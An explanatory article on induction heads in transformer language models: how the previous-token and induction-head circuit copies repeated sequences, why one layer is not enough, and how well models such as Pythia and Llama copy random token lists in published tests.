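# What induction heads predict about copying and repetition in language models

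## What are induction heads, and what does it mean to predict behaviour from them?

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. When part of a text repeats something from earlier in the same text, the head finds the earlier occurrence and makes whatever followed it more probable as the next word. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first described induction heads in December 2021. They remain a standard worked example in research on the inner workings of language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, discusses them in three chapters.

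If a model trained only to continue text is given fifty words or word fragments picked at random from its vocabulary, followed by the first ten again in the same order, it will normally continue with the eleventh. Grammar and meaning do not favour the eleventh item over any other, and the list almost certainly never appeared in the model's training text. The only basis for the prediction is that the eleventh item came right after the tenth the first time. Someone who knows that the model contains induction heads can predict this continuation without running the model.

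### Tokens, loss and attention heads

The units in that list are tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word. In the models studied in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), "Ralph" with a space before it can be one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes two, "R" and "alph". Those models had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At every position in a text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that really came next. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that this objective tells us little about how a model meets it, so anyone who wants to know has to look inside the model.

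Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, measured in nats. A token with probability one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a token with probability one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. In the opening case, no model can average less than about 10.8 nats on the fifty random tokens, because that is the loss from spreading probability evenly over 50,000 options. The loss is just as high on the first repeated token, because nothing yet shows that the list has started over. From the second repeated token onward, the loss can drop close to zero. It is rarely ambiguous where to copy from, because fifty random draws from 50,000 tokens contain a duplicate only about one time in forty.

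A transformer processes text in a sequence of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96. Each position in the text has a long list of numbers, and every layer adds its results to that list. Within a layer, several attention heads work in parallel. For each position, a head divides a total weight of one among that position and the earlier ones, then moves information from the heavily weighted positions to the current one. A head "attends to" a token when it puts a large share of this weight on the token's position. Attention heads are the only parts of a standard transformer that carry information between positions. The rest of each layer, the MLP, transforms the information at each position separately.

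The model in the opening case, which had learned only to continue text, is a base model. A chat model starts out the same way and is then trained further to act as an assistant. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the usual assistant persona as helpful, honest and harmless. The difference matters for experiments on copying because a chat model given fifty random words might ask what the user wants done with them. A base model has not been trained to help a user or follow instructions, so its continuation gives a more direct view of the copying.

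### A definition by behaviour

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small models with two layers and no MLPs. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, some heads in the second layer often attended to an earlier instance of the token that was about to come next. This suggested that the heads find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token after it. If so, they should also work on random tokens, where statistics about which words usually follow which are useless. Elhage and colleagues called this "likely the hardest test one can give them". They ran a random sequence, repeated three times, through the model, and the heads behaved as predicted. The model's weights also fitted this account, including the role of a second head one layer earlier, which the next section explains.

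Reading weights in this way becomes much harder in large models with MLPs, so in March 2022 the same team switched to defining induction heads by their behaviour. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write the pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If token A was followed by token B earlier, and A has just occurred again, the head makes B more likely. A and B can be any tokens. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", these heads promote "sat", then "on", and so on through the sentence.

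To qualify as an induction head, an attention head must do two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and it must raise the probability of the token it attends to (copying). The test uses random tokens because, on ordinary text, a head that attends to any earlier word that would fit the sentence could pass for an induction head.

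Both properties come in degrees. The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the right earlier token. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on thirty sequences of fifty random tokens, with each sequence given twice, and averaged the results. Seven of the model's 1,024 attention heads passed the thresholds for both prefix matching and copying. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) ran a similar test on SpiritLM, a model that handles both text and recorded speech. It found a similar spread of prefix-matching heads whether the fifty tokens stood for text, speech or a mixture, although the scores varied in strength.

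Researchers decide for themselves how high a head must score to count as an induction head, so counts from different papers are hard to compare. For example, one of the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues discuss in their largest model scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying.

Predicting that a model with induction heads will copy repeated random tokens is partly circular, because induction heads are defined as heads that do this, so the opening case should not be given too much weight. The prediction is not entirely circular, because the definition concerns one head, while a model's output depends on all its heads and MLPs together, some of which may push the probabilities elsewhere. A model's copying also doesn't show how many induction heads it has. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) studied models with an extra component built for copying. These models reproduced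 the second half of a random sequence almost perfectly, but had only four induction heads on a test where ordinary models of the same size had 13 to 15. The more demanding predictions are about things the definition doesn't cover, such as what happens on ordinary text, when the ability appears in training, and which mistakes a model makes.

Ablation is the most direct way to check whether a head matters for the output. Researchers switch the head off and measure what the model can no longer do. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the output of every induction head with zeros while models predicted artificial token sequences. Two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), then did no better than chance. A third, with 3 billion, did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off an equal number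 of other heads, picked at random, had little or no effect. This control is needed because damage to any part of a network might lower its performance.

The result for the 3-billion-parameter model suggests that something besides the induction heads contributed to its behaviour. This seems to be common. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in that behaviour, and they note that the mechanism of induction grows more complex in larger models. Predictions based on the circuit alone are therefore likely to fail some of the time.

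### Two meanings of "in-context learning"

Much of the interest in induction heads comes from the claim that they account for most in-context learning. Researchers use "in-context learning" in two senses, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

In the first meaning, in-context learning is the fall in loss along a text, which occurs because the model has more context for predicting later tokens. Olsson and colleagues measure it by subtracting the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th. In their trained models the difference is roughly 0.4 nats, so the actual token gets about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Surprisingly, the difference is about the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its lead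 within the first ten tokens.

The second meaning of in-context learning is picking up a task from examples in the input. Given a few English words with their French translations and then an English word alone, the model supplies the French. GPT-3 became famous for this ability. Nobody would expect a two-layer model to match a 13-billion-parameter model at this, so the token-loss difference cannot be a good measure of it.

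Literal copying helps with the first kind of learning when names and phrases recur. Its use for the second kind is less clear, because the right answer often does not appear in the input. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a head that matched the colon and copied what came after it would promote "cold" or "short", but the answer is "late". Such tasks are called abstractive.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models also perform a looser kind of matching, in which the earlier text need only resemble the current text. They found a head that copies random tokens and also, in a passage given in English, French and German, attends to earlier words that match the meaning of the next word. This shows that looser matching is possible, but not how much few-shot learning (learning a task from examples in the prompt) depends on it, and the team rated its own evidence for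 large models as correlational. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that Yin and Steinhardt found in 2025 that a different set of heads, which they named function vector heads, does the learning from examples. We may therefore learn rather little about how a model handles a new task from what the induction circuit predicts about repeated text.

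### Three ways to predict a machine

Prediction from a circuit is one of several ways to predict what a system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguishes three, using a chess-playing computer as his example. Taking the physical stance means working out the computer's next move from its physical state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Taking the design stance means working from the program and assuming that each part does its job. Taking the intentional stance means treating the computer as a rational agent that has information about the board and wants to win, and asking what its best move would be. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex to predict from the first two stances. The choice between stances is practical, and one can take the intentional stance without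 believing that the computer really has beliefs.

Predicting behaviour from induction heads is an example of what Dennett calls the design stance. Training produced these heads, and researchers worked out their function afterwards. The design stance still applies because it doesn't require a designer, and Dennett also uses it for hearts and kidneys.

A design-stance prediction goes wrong when a part malfunctions, while an intentional-stance prediction goes wrong when the system's design is less than optimal for its goals, because the system then will not do the rational thing.

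Using the intentional stance requires ascribing a suitable goal to the system. The rule in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) is to ascribe the desires that a system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Ascribing bizarre or harmful desires requires a special explanation. An attributable goal, in this sense, is a desire that an observer could reasonably ascribe to a system and then use to predict what it does. Winning is an attributable goal for the chess computer. The natural candidate for a base model is predicting the next token accurately, and for a chat model it is helping the user. Explaining a model's repetition by a desire to repeat itself would only restate the observation.

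In the opening case, we can predict the eleventh token either from the circuit or by supposing that the model "wants" to predict the text and has the information that the list has started again. To tell these accounts apart, we need cases where their predictions differ. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation looks better. For language models, the most useful cases are those in which repeating earlier text serves no goal that we could plausibly ascribe to the model, or works against one. Which behaviours does the induction circuit let us predict, which does it miss, and would an account based on beliefs and desires have done as well?

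## How does the circuit copy a sequence, step by step?

Given only the token "N", OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 predicts common endings such as "athan" or "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it gives "athan" a much higher probability. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses this example to describe the smallest circuit that could explain the change. In the notation [A][B] … [A] → [B], "N" is A and "athan" is B. The circuit consists of a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in a later layer, which uses information that the previous-token head has written.

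### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention head has two parts, which Elhage and colleagues call the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit. The first sets how much attention the current position pays to each earlier position, and the second sets what information moves from those positions to the current one.

The query-key circuit compares vectors, which are lists of numbers. From the information at the current position, the head computes a query. From the information at every position it can attend to, it computes a key. Multiplying the query and a key entry by entry and adding up the results gives a match score. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

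weight on position j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^(score) over all positions)

Because the function is exponential, a moderate lead in score becomes a large lead in attention.

In the output-value circuit, the head computes a third vector, the value, at every position. It averages the values, weighted by attention, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds the product to the current position's list of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts that list into a score for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The direct effect of an output-value circuit can therefore be written as a table that gives, for each token the head could attend to, the resulting change in every token's logit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries. In a copying head, attending to a token mainly raises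 that same token's logit.

Researchers can study the two circuits separately. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining running the model twice on the same text, recording every head's attention weights the first time and holding them fixed the second. In a model without MLPs, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens, which is far easier to analyse.

Other attention heads also copy tokens. Elhage and colleagues estimated that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied the tokens they attended to. Induction heads differ in which token they attend to.

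### The two heads in order

At every position, whether or not the text later repeats, the previous-token head attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity forward. At "athan", it adds a record that the previous token was "N". This record does not overwrite "athan", because each head reads and writes only a small part of a position's list of numbers, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands. Real previous-token heads are slightly less exact. The one that Elhage and colleagues examined also attended somewhat to the current token and the token two places back.

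The induction head sits in a later layer, so the records are already in place when it operates. At the second "N", its query represents "N". Its keys come mainly from the records rather than from the tokens at those positions. The key at "athan" therefore also represents "N" and matches the query, so most of the attention goes to "athan". Elhage and colleagues describe the trick as computing the keys from tokens one place back. If the head matched "N" against the tokens themselves, it would attend to the first "N", one position too early to be useful.

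In this kind of connection, called K-composition, a later head builds its keys from an earlier head's output. In Q-composition, the later head builds its queries from that output, and in V-composition, it builds its values from it.

Once the head attends to "athan", its output-value circuit copies the token by adding a vector at the second "N". This vector raises the logit of "athan", so the model is more likely to produce it.

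Often the current token has not occurred before, so no key matches. The attention weights must still add up to one. Elhage and colleagues found that in this case their induction heads attend to a special token at the start of the text. The value there is small, so the head adds almost nothing.

Several kinds of evidence, mostly from small models, support this account. Elhage and colleagues checked it against the weights of a trained two-layer model. If the account is right, the matrix that matches queries with records and the matrix that does the copying should both map a token roughly to itself. Matrices like that tend to have positive eigenvalues, while a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a particular direction, and is negative if the matrix flips it.) In all the induction heads, both matrices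 had predominantly positive eigenvalues. This shows that the matrices copy on average, but a matrix can pass the test and still lower the logits of some tokens. The team later corrected a software error that had hidden some of the connections between heads, and found that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer simple enough to understand completely, with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. Its task was to read a list of items with labels and then give the label of one of the items. In the first layer, each position attended to the one before it, so each label carried a record of its item. In the second, the final item attended to the label that carried a record of the same item, and the output layer produced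 that label. In an even simpler version of the model, 19 numbers described all the weights, and only three of them ended up large, one for each of these steps.

Interventions support the same account. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a two-layer model that solved a similar task. Cutting the direct route from the first layer's heads to the output, while leaving the second layer's attention and values intact, lowered accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 percent. The first layer's heads therefore contribute almost entirely through the second layer. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports removing previous-token heads from two models with about a billion parameters. In Pythia 1B, removing eight of them cut the share of correct answers on an artificial induction test from 4.05 percent to zero, while removing randomly chosen heads left it at 4.40 percent. In OLMo 1B,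 removing previous-token heads cut it from 1 percent to zero. Both drops are in the expected direction, but they are weak evidence because the models got so few answers right to begin with.

### A worked example

Suppose a text of 100 tokens starts with "copper ladder seven moss", continues with 95 unrelated tokens, and ends with "copper" again. At this last position, the induction head can attend to any of the 100 positions, but only the "ladder" position contains the information that "copper" came just before it. Suppose "ladder" gets a match score of 8 and the other 99 positions all get 0. Since e^8 is about 2,981 and e^0 is 1, the share of attention on "ladder" is 2,981 / (2,981 + 99), or about 97 percent. Each of the other positions gets about 0.03 percent.

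The scores are invented, but the result is realistic. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives prefix-matching scores between 0.869 and 0.978 for eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a head that attends at random.

The share also depends on how many positions compete. With 9,999 competitors instead of 99, a score of 8 would put only 23 percent of the attention on "ladder", and getting back to 97 percent would take a score of about 12.6. A score that is high enough in a short text could therefore be too low in a long one.

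The attention that goes elsewhere also has some effect. According to *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), the circuit can do something similar to the smoothing used in older statistical language models, which reserved a little probability for continuations they had not seen. As the attention scores become large, the circuit approaches simply counting what followed A earlier in the text.

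Attention of 97 percent does not give "ladder" a probability of 97 percent. If the other 49,999 tokens in the vocabulary all have a logit of 0, "ladder" needs a logit of 10.8 to reach a probability of 50 percent, and 14.3 to reach 97 percent. Several heads can supply this logit together, because their contributions add up.

Suppose the model does produce "ladder". That becomes the current token, so the induction head's query now stands for "ladder". The matching record is at "seven", so the head attends to that position and promotes "seven". Once the model produces "seven", the query stands for "seven", the matching record is at "moss", and the head promotes "moss". The circuit can copy a thousand tokens verbatim by repeating this step for each one. The head uses the latest token to find its place in the sequence again each time, and the circuit doesn't store the sequence or keep track of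 its place between steps.

Long exact copies therefore require near-certainty at each step. If the model samples each token from its probabilities, and the right token always has a probability of 97 percent, the chance of getting fifty in a row right is only about 22 percent. At 99.9 percent per token, it is about 95 percent. A single wrong token can also end the copy. If the model produces "glass" instead of "seven", the next query stands for "glass", and the minimal circuit has no way to return to "moss".

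The circuit also has no built-in stopping point. Suppose a text consists of a list given twice. The list's last token also appeared at the end of the first pass, where the list's first token followed it. The circuit therefore promotes the first token again, and a third pass begins.

### Why one layer is not enough

Attention heads in the same layer work in parallel, so none of them can use another's output. In a model with only one layer, the key at "athan" and the query at the second "N" can each reflect only their own token and its position. The key therefore contains no information that "athan" followed "N". Muşat and colleagues write that B (here "athan") and the second A (the second "N") "initially have no shared information".

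One-layer models do copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues found that heads in these models attend to earlier tokens that, based on the training data, could plausibly come next, and raise the probability of those tokens. Some heads come close to induction for particular words. For example, after " Ralph" has appeared as a single token, they predict "alph" when they later see "R". But this depends on learned statistics about particular tokens, so it would not help with an arbitrary new pair.

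*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a limit on what a single layer can do. In its version of the task, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none.

The proof uses two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a string of k bits (zeros and ones), and Bob needs the bit at one place in the string. Alice can send Bob one message but doesn't know which place matters, so the message must contain at least k bits. The model is given a text in which Alice's bits alternate with tokens chosen by Bob. Bob's tokens are all zeros except a question mark just before the bit he needs. The text ends with another question mark. A model that performs the task will output the bit Bob needs, because that bit followed the earlier question mark.

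In a one-layer model, each head's result at the final question mark comes from sums over all the positions, and each term depends only on one token and its position. Alice can therefore add up the terms for her own tokens and send Bob only the totals for each head. Bob adds the remaining terms and works out the model's answer. The totals must contain at least k bits, because Bob can't get the answer from a shorter message. The model's size (the number of heads, times the dimension of its vectors, times the bits of precision) must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the dimension can stay fixed while the precision grows only with the logarithm of the length. The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can write Bob's question mark into the position of Alice's bit, so Alice can no longer compute her terms without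 knowing Bob's tokens.

The theorem leaves open whether a one-layer model of practical size could do the task. The small models that Elhage and colleagues studied typically had 12 heads and vectors of 768 dimensions. Multiplying these gives over 9,000, even before counting precision, and the models read at most 2,048 tokens. The evidence that one-layer models of this size don't learn the task comes from training them. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two layers. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports the same for a simplified copying task. Single-layer models failed, while in a successful model previous-token heads formed in the first layer and induction heads in the second.

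*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can match on any fixed number of preceding tokens, not just one. The one-layer limit applies to standard transformers. Olsson and colleagues got around it by changing the architecture so that each key also includes the key of the token before it.

### A version that shifts positions

GPT-2 seems to contain a second version of the circuit. Olsson and colleagues call it pointer arithmetic, after the programming technique of finding data by doing arithmetic on memory addresses. In the "Nathan" example, a head in an earlier layer attends from the second "N" to the first and copies its position, say position 1. The induction head uses that position to build its query, shifts it forward by one and attends to position 2, which holds "athan". The shift is easy when a model encodes positions with sine waves, because moving forward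 one position then amounts to rotating a vector.

In this version, the induction head's queries depend on an earlier head, which is called Q-composition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares the two versions and shows that a psychological model of how people remember events can be rewritten as an induction head that shifts positions.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) provides some direct evidence for the first half of this mechanism. It identifies two heads in GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, that attend strongly from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence. The paper hypothesizes that these heads copy the position of that occurrence but, for lack of time, omits some of the checks that would confirm this.

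This version requires the model to store positions in the same list of numbers as the tokens, so that heads can move them. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied do not do this, and neither do models that use the popular rotary method of encoding position. Even where the architecture allows it, this version seems to form less easily, according to *Induction heads—illustrated*, an online walkthrough of the circuit. A model could in principle work out positions for itself and use those, but the walkthrough reports no known evidence that this happens.

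The position-shifting version calculates with positions but still finds the place to copy from by matching tokens, so both versions predict the same continuation on a simple repeated sequence. Ablating the previous-token heads could distinguish them, because it should stop the version that relies on K-composition and leave the position-shifting version working.

### What the circuit implies

This is the simplest circuit that works, and real induction heads are often more complicated. *some common confusion about induction heads*, a March 2023 post by a researcher who had worked at Redwood Research, points out that even in two-layer models the heads use many more paths than the minimal circuit. It also warns against assuming that heads in large models work the same way, because researchers usually identify those heads by their behaviour on random tokens. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs*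 (2024) offers evidence that some induction heads match a long stretch of preceding text and others a short one, which may explain why models have so many heads that seem redundant.

We can still derive definite predictions from the minimal circuit. Implications 1 and 2 below are close to the behaviour that defines an induction head, so we learn less from confirming them than from confirming the other four.

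1. Copying should not depend on what A and B mean. The match compares one occurrence of A with another, and the identity of B plays almost no part in it, so nearly any pair of tokens should work. Some heads may specialise in certain kinds of token, and some also match words by meaning, so modest differences between kinds of text would not refute this. A general failure on unfamiliar pairs would.

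2. Copying should appear only on the second pass. During the first pass through a sequence without internal repeats, no position carries a record that matches the current token. As with the fifty random tokens, the improvement should start at the second token of the repeat, or slightly later for heads that need a longer match.

3. Copying should need two layers. A standard transformer with a single attention layer should gain little when an arbitrary sequence repeats, however long its training lasts.

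4. Copying should cause errors where the earlier continuation no longer holds. The circuit promotes B because B came next before, even if the text has moved on. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that models became worse at predicting this "Potter" during the stretch of training in which induction heads formed.

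5. Copying should become ambiguous where the same context occurs many times. Suppose A has occurred three times, twice before B and once before C. If all three matches score equally, B gets about two thirds of the attention and C about one third. Some heads can narrow the choice by using the tokens that came before A: Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, found that such heads attend to the continuations that actually help to predict later tokens. Matching a longer stretch of text helps only if the stretches differ.

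6. Nothing in the circuit checks whether copying is useful. The induction head's attention depends on whether tokens match, and no part of the minimal circuit represents the purpose of the text or whether a reader would want the repetition. Training produces the circuit because copying lowers the loss on average, but this gives the circuit no way to detect the cases where copying raises it. Other parts of the model may detect them and lower the probability of B. The implication is therefore that the circuit will promote B in these cases as well, even when the model's final output does not repeat it.

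## Will a model continue any repeated sequence, even random tokens?

Olsson and colleagues wrote that the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] applies "regardless of what A and B are". If so, a model should continue any sequence that has already occurred once in its input, even a meaningless one.

A repeated list of random tokens is a good test because the list almost certainly didn't appear in the training text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 sequences of ten, while even the largest training sets contain only trillions of tokens. A model that completes "The cat sat on the", however, might be relying on thousands of similar sentences it was trained on.

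A long list of random tokens is unlike anything in the model's training data, so if the model fails to copy it, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than a weak copying mechanism.

### Four ways to measure copying

The simplest measure is the average loss on the second pass. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats per token. A model that copies perfectly has that loss only on the first repeated token, so its average over a list of fifty tokens is about 0.2 nats.

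*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives formulas for three other measures. Let n be the length of the list, usually 50, so that the second pass runs from position n + 1 to position 2n. For a single attention head,

prefix-matching score = (1/n) × sum, for i from n + 1 to 2n, of the attention from position i to position i − n + 1

With n = 50, position 51 holds the same token as position 1, so the score counts the head's attention from position 51 to position 2. The score measures only where the head attends, so a head can score highly and still have little effect on the output.

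Logit attribution measures that effect. Multiplying the head's output by the matrices that lead to the model's final scores gives the amount that the head adds to each token's logit. After centring these amounts and keeping the positive ones, researchers calculate

logit attribution = amount added to the correct token / amount added to the other tokens in the list

Logit attribution measures only the head's direct effect on the logits. It stays the same if a later layer amplifies or cancels the head's output.

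Associative-recall accuracy applies to the whole model:

recall accuracy = (1/n) × number of positions from n + 1 to 2n at which the model's most probable token is the correct one

Even a perfect copier will normally get position n + 1 wrong, so the practical maximum accuracy for fifty tokens is 98 percent. Accuracy also doesn't reflect partial progress. If training moves the correct token from rank 50,257 to rank 2, accuracy stays at zero. The average rank of the correct token shows this progress earlier. In a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters, accuracy rose slightly later in training than the other measures. Neither accuracy nor average rank shows which heads are responsible.

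### How well do ordinary models copy?

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the test called Literal Sequence Copying. The input is a random prefix, a target token, a gap of unrelated random tokens, and then the prefix again. For example, after "copper ladder seven moss glass river copper ladder seven", the correct answer is "moss". The model passes if it gives the target a higher probability than any other token.

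They drew the tokens from a standard collection of English texts and ran 1,000 sequences for each combination of prefix and gap length. The models included Pythia, a family of open base models in many sizes, and Meta's Llama models. With a gap of ten tokens, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Prefix length | Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
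| 1 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 21.8 | 91.3 | 97.6 | 99.7 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 48.5 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 51.8 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Once five tokens have repeated, every base model with at least 410 million parameters gets more than 95 percent right at this gap length. Memorised text can't explain that, so the circuit's main prediction holds. The smallest models mostly fail. Pythia 70M has six layers and the circuit needs only two, so having enough layers doesn't guarantee that a model copies well.

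Models do worst when the prefix is a single token, where Pythia 12B gets almost one answer in five wrong. This is surprising because a one-token prefix is the literal pattern [A][B] … [A], and the minimal circuit needs only that one match.

Niu and colleagues also inserted different random tokens into the two copies of the prefix, while keeping the token just before the target the same. This shouldn't affect a head that matches only the latest token. But with a ten-token prefix, Pythia 12B's accuracy fell from 99.9 percent to 84.4 percent when they inserted five tokens, and to 70.7 percent when they inserted ten.

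Real models seem to use a longer match than the minimal circuit does. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research found direct evidence of this in two-layer models, in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Scherlis replaced an induction head's attention scores with simple rules and measured how much of the head's contribution to lowering the loss remained. A rule that matched one token, and otherwise attended to the start of the text, preserved about 65 percent of that contribution. Adding two-token matches preserved another 10 percent.

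This makes sense given the models' training data. In ordinary text, a single repeated word is weak evidence that the next word will repeat too. For example, "the" is followed by a different word almost every time. Five words repeated in the same order are much stronger evidence, so a model that copies more readily after a longer match will usually have a lower loss.

### Does it matter how common the tokens are?

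Niu and colleagues dispute the phrase "regardless of what A and B are", arguing that models copy rare tokens less well. They estimated how common a token is from its number in the vocabulary. The software that builds the vocabulary merges the most common strings of characters first, so common tokens tend to have low numbers. They ran the copying test separately on tokens from each block of 1,000 numbers, using a ten-token prefix and a ten-token gap.

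Accuracy fell as the numbers rose, with a correlation of about −0.70 for the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and −0.76 for the one with 12 billion. Accuracy on the common whole words used in the main test was 98.6 to 99.9 percent, higher than on any block. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tokens shrank early in training and levelled off after about 20,000 of the 143,000 steps. It was similar in models of different sizes, so more training or a larger model would probably not remove it.

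A correlation measures how regular a decline is, but not how large. Tokens with high numbers may also differ from common words in ways other than rarity. For example, they may be longer or more often capitalised.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, controlled for many of these differences. The team counted how often each token occurs in Pythia's training text. They used only whole lower-case words and sorted them into four frequency bands with the same mix of word lengths. The most common words in the test were roughly 150 times as frequent as the rarest. The prefix had five tokens and the gap had ten.

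Only the smallest model, Pythia 70M, had clear trouble with rare words. It got 30.1 percent right in the lowest frequency band and 67.0 percent in the highest. The four larger models, with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, got at least 92.9 percent right in every band, and word frequency had no statistically significant effect on their accuracy. The main comparison left out an even rarer band because it contained only 97 suitable words.

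Pythia 160M got at least 92.9 percent in the follow-up, compared with 48.5 percent in the earlier study with the same prefix and gap lengths. The choice of words may explain much of the difference, since the follow-up used no word fragments or capitals and never used the same word twice by chance. The model version may also matter, because Pythia comes in two versions trained on slightly different data, and Bayat Makou and colleagues chose the one that copied better in preliminary tests. Either way, how common a word is seems to matter less than the first study suggested.

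They also checked whether models use different circuits for rare and common words. Their method tests the connections between components one at a time, removes those that barely affect the model's output, and treats the rest as the circuit. They ran it three times per model on each of the four bands and a mixed sample, which gave 75 circuits across five models.

The same computation seems to copy rare and common words, as the induction circuit implies. The circuits for different frequency bands shared only some of their connections, but two runs on the same band also gave different circuits. When the researchers added connections found for only one band to the core that all bands shared, accuracy on the other bands rose 81 to 97 percent as much as it did on the original band. The method would not detect differences finer than connections between whole components.

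### Does copying survive over a long distance?

The tests above only required copying over short distances. *Copy-Paste Language Models* tested 1.7-billion-parameter models on random lists of different lengths and found that ordinary models copied less well as the list grew. When given the same 1,024 random tokens twice, the ordinary model with full attention had an average loss of 13.8 nats on the second pass. This is worse than blind guessing, even though the whole input was only half as long as the model's training texts.

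A loss of 13.8 nats means the model gave the correct token a probability of about one in a million. Guessing uniformly from its vocabulary of 49,152 tokens would have given that token a probability of one in 49,152. A model that predicts ordinary English can do worse than uniform guessing because it gives most random tokens almost no probability. This model had probably largely stopped copying and was predicting ordinary English instead.

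Attention spread over more positions could cause some of this decline, as in the worked example with "copper" and "ladder", but it's unlikely to explain all of it. In another test, the same model read up to about 4,000 tokens of filler sentences containing a seven-digit number, then had to give the number in answer to a question. It succeeded almost every time, even though it had more positions to choose from and often had to look further back. The question gave it more to match on than a single random token would. Still, long stretches of random tokens seem to cause trouble of their own. The repeated-list test can't separate this effect from that of distance, because a longer list increases both the number of random tokens and the distance.

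The models with a built-in copying component did much better. This component scores every earlier position and can give probability directly to the token there. A special "copy" entry in the vocabulary controls how much it contributes to the prediction. With full attention, or a mixture of full attention and attention limited to nearby tokens, these models predicted the second pass almost perfectly at every length tested, with far fewer induction heads than the ordinary models.

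*Copy-Paste Language Models* attributes much of the difference to the last step of an ordinary model, which turns a list of 2,048 numbers into scores for 49,152 tokens. The training signal that corrects the model has to pass back through this step, and in a smaller model with 135 million parameters, over 99 percent of it was lost there.

A transformer is not guaranteed to learn to repeat a single token. In an even simpler task, 135-million-parameter models had to learn sequences that repeated one symbol. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, the ordinary model reached only 34 percent accuracy, while the model with the copying component solved the task at every vocabulary size.

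The claim that a model will continue any repeated sequence is therefore too strong. A base model with at least 400 million parameters will usually continue a repeated list if the list is fairly short, it consists of ordinary words, and several of them have already repeated. We should expect more errors after a single repeated token or with unusual tokens, and possibly complete failure when the list runs to a thousand tokens.

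### Can models copy backwards?

An induction head promotes the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so it doesn't help a model reproduce a list in reverse. To reverse the list "copper ladder seven moss", for example, the model must produce "seven" after "moss". A previous-token head has already stored "seven" at the position of "moss" in the original list. A later head could attend from the current "moss" to that position and copy the stored token. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) call such a head an anti-induction head in *Born a Transformer*.

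The two kinds of head are about equally simple. Veitsman and colleagues also prove that, when no token occurs twice in the list, forward and backward copying belong to the same class of tasks, for which theory predicts that a transformer can learn a method that works on longer lists than it trained on. Architecture alone therefore gives no reason to expect one direction to be harder.

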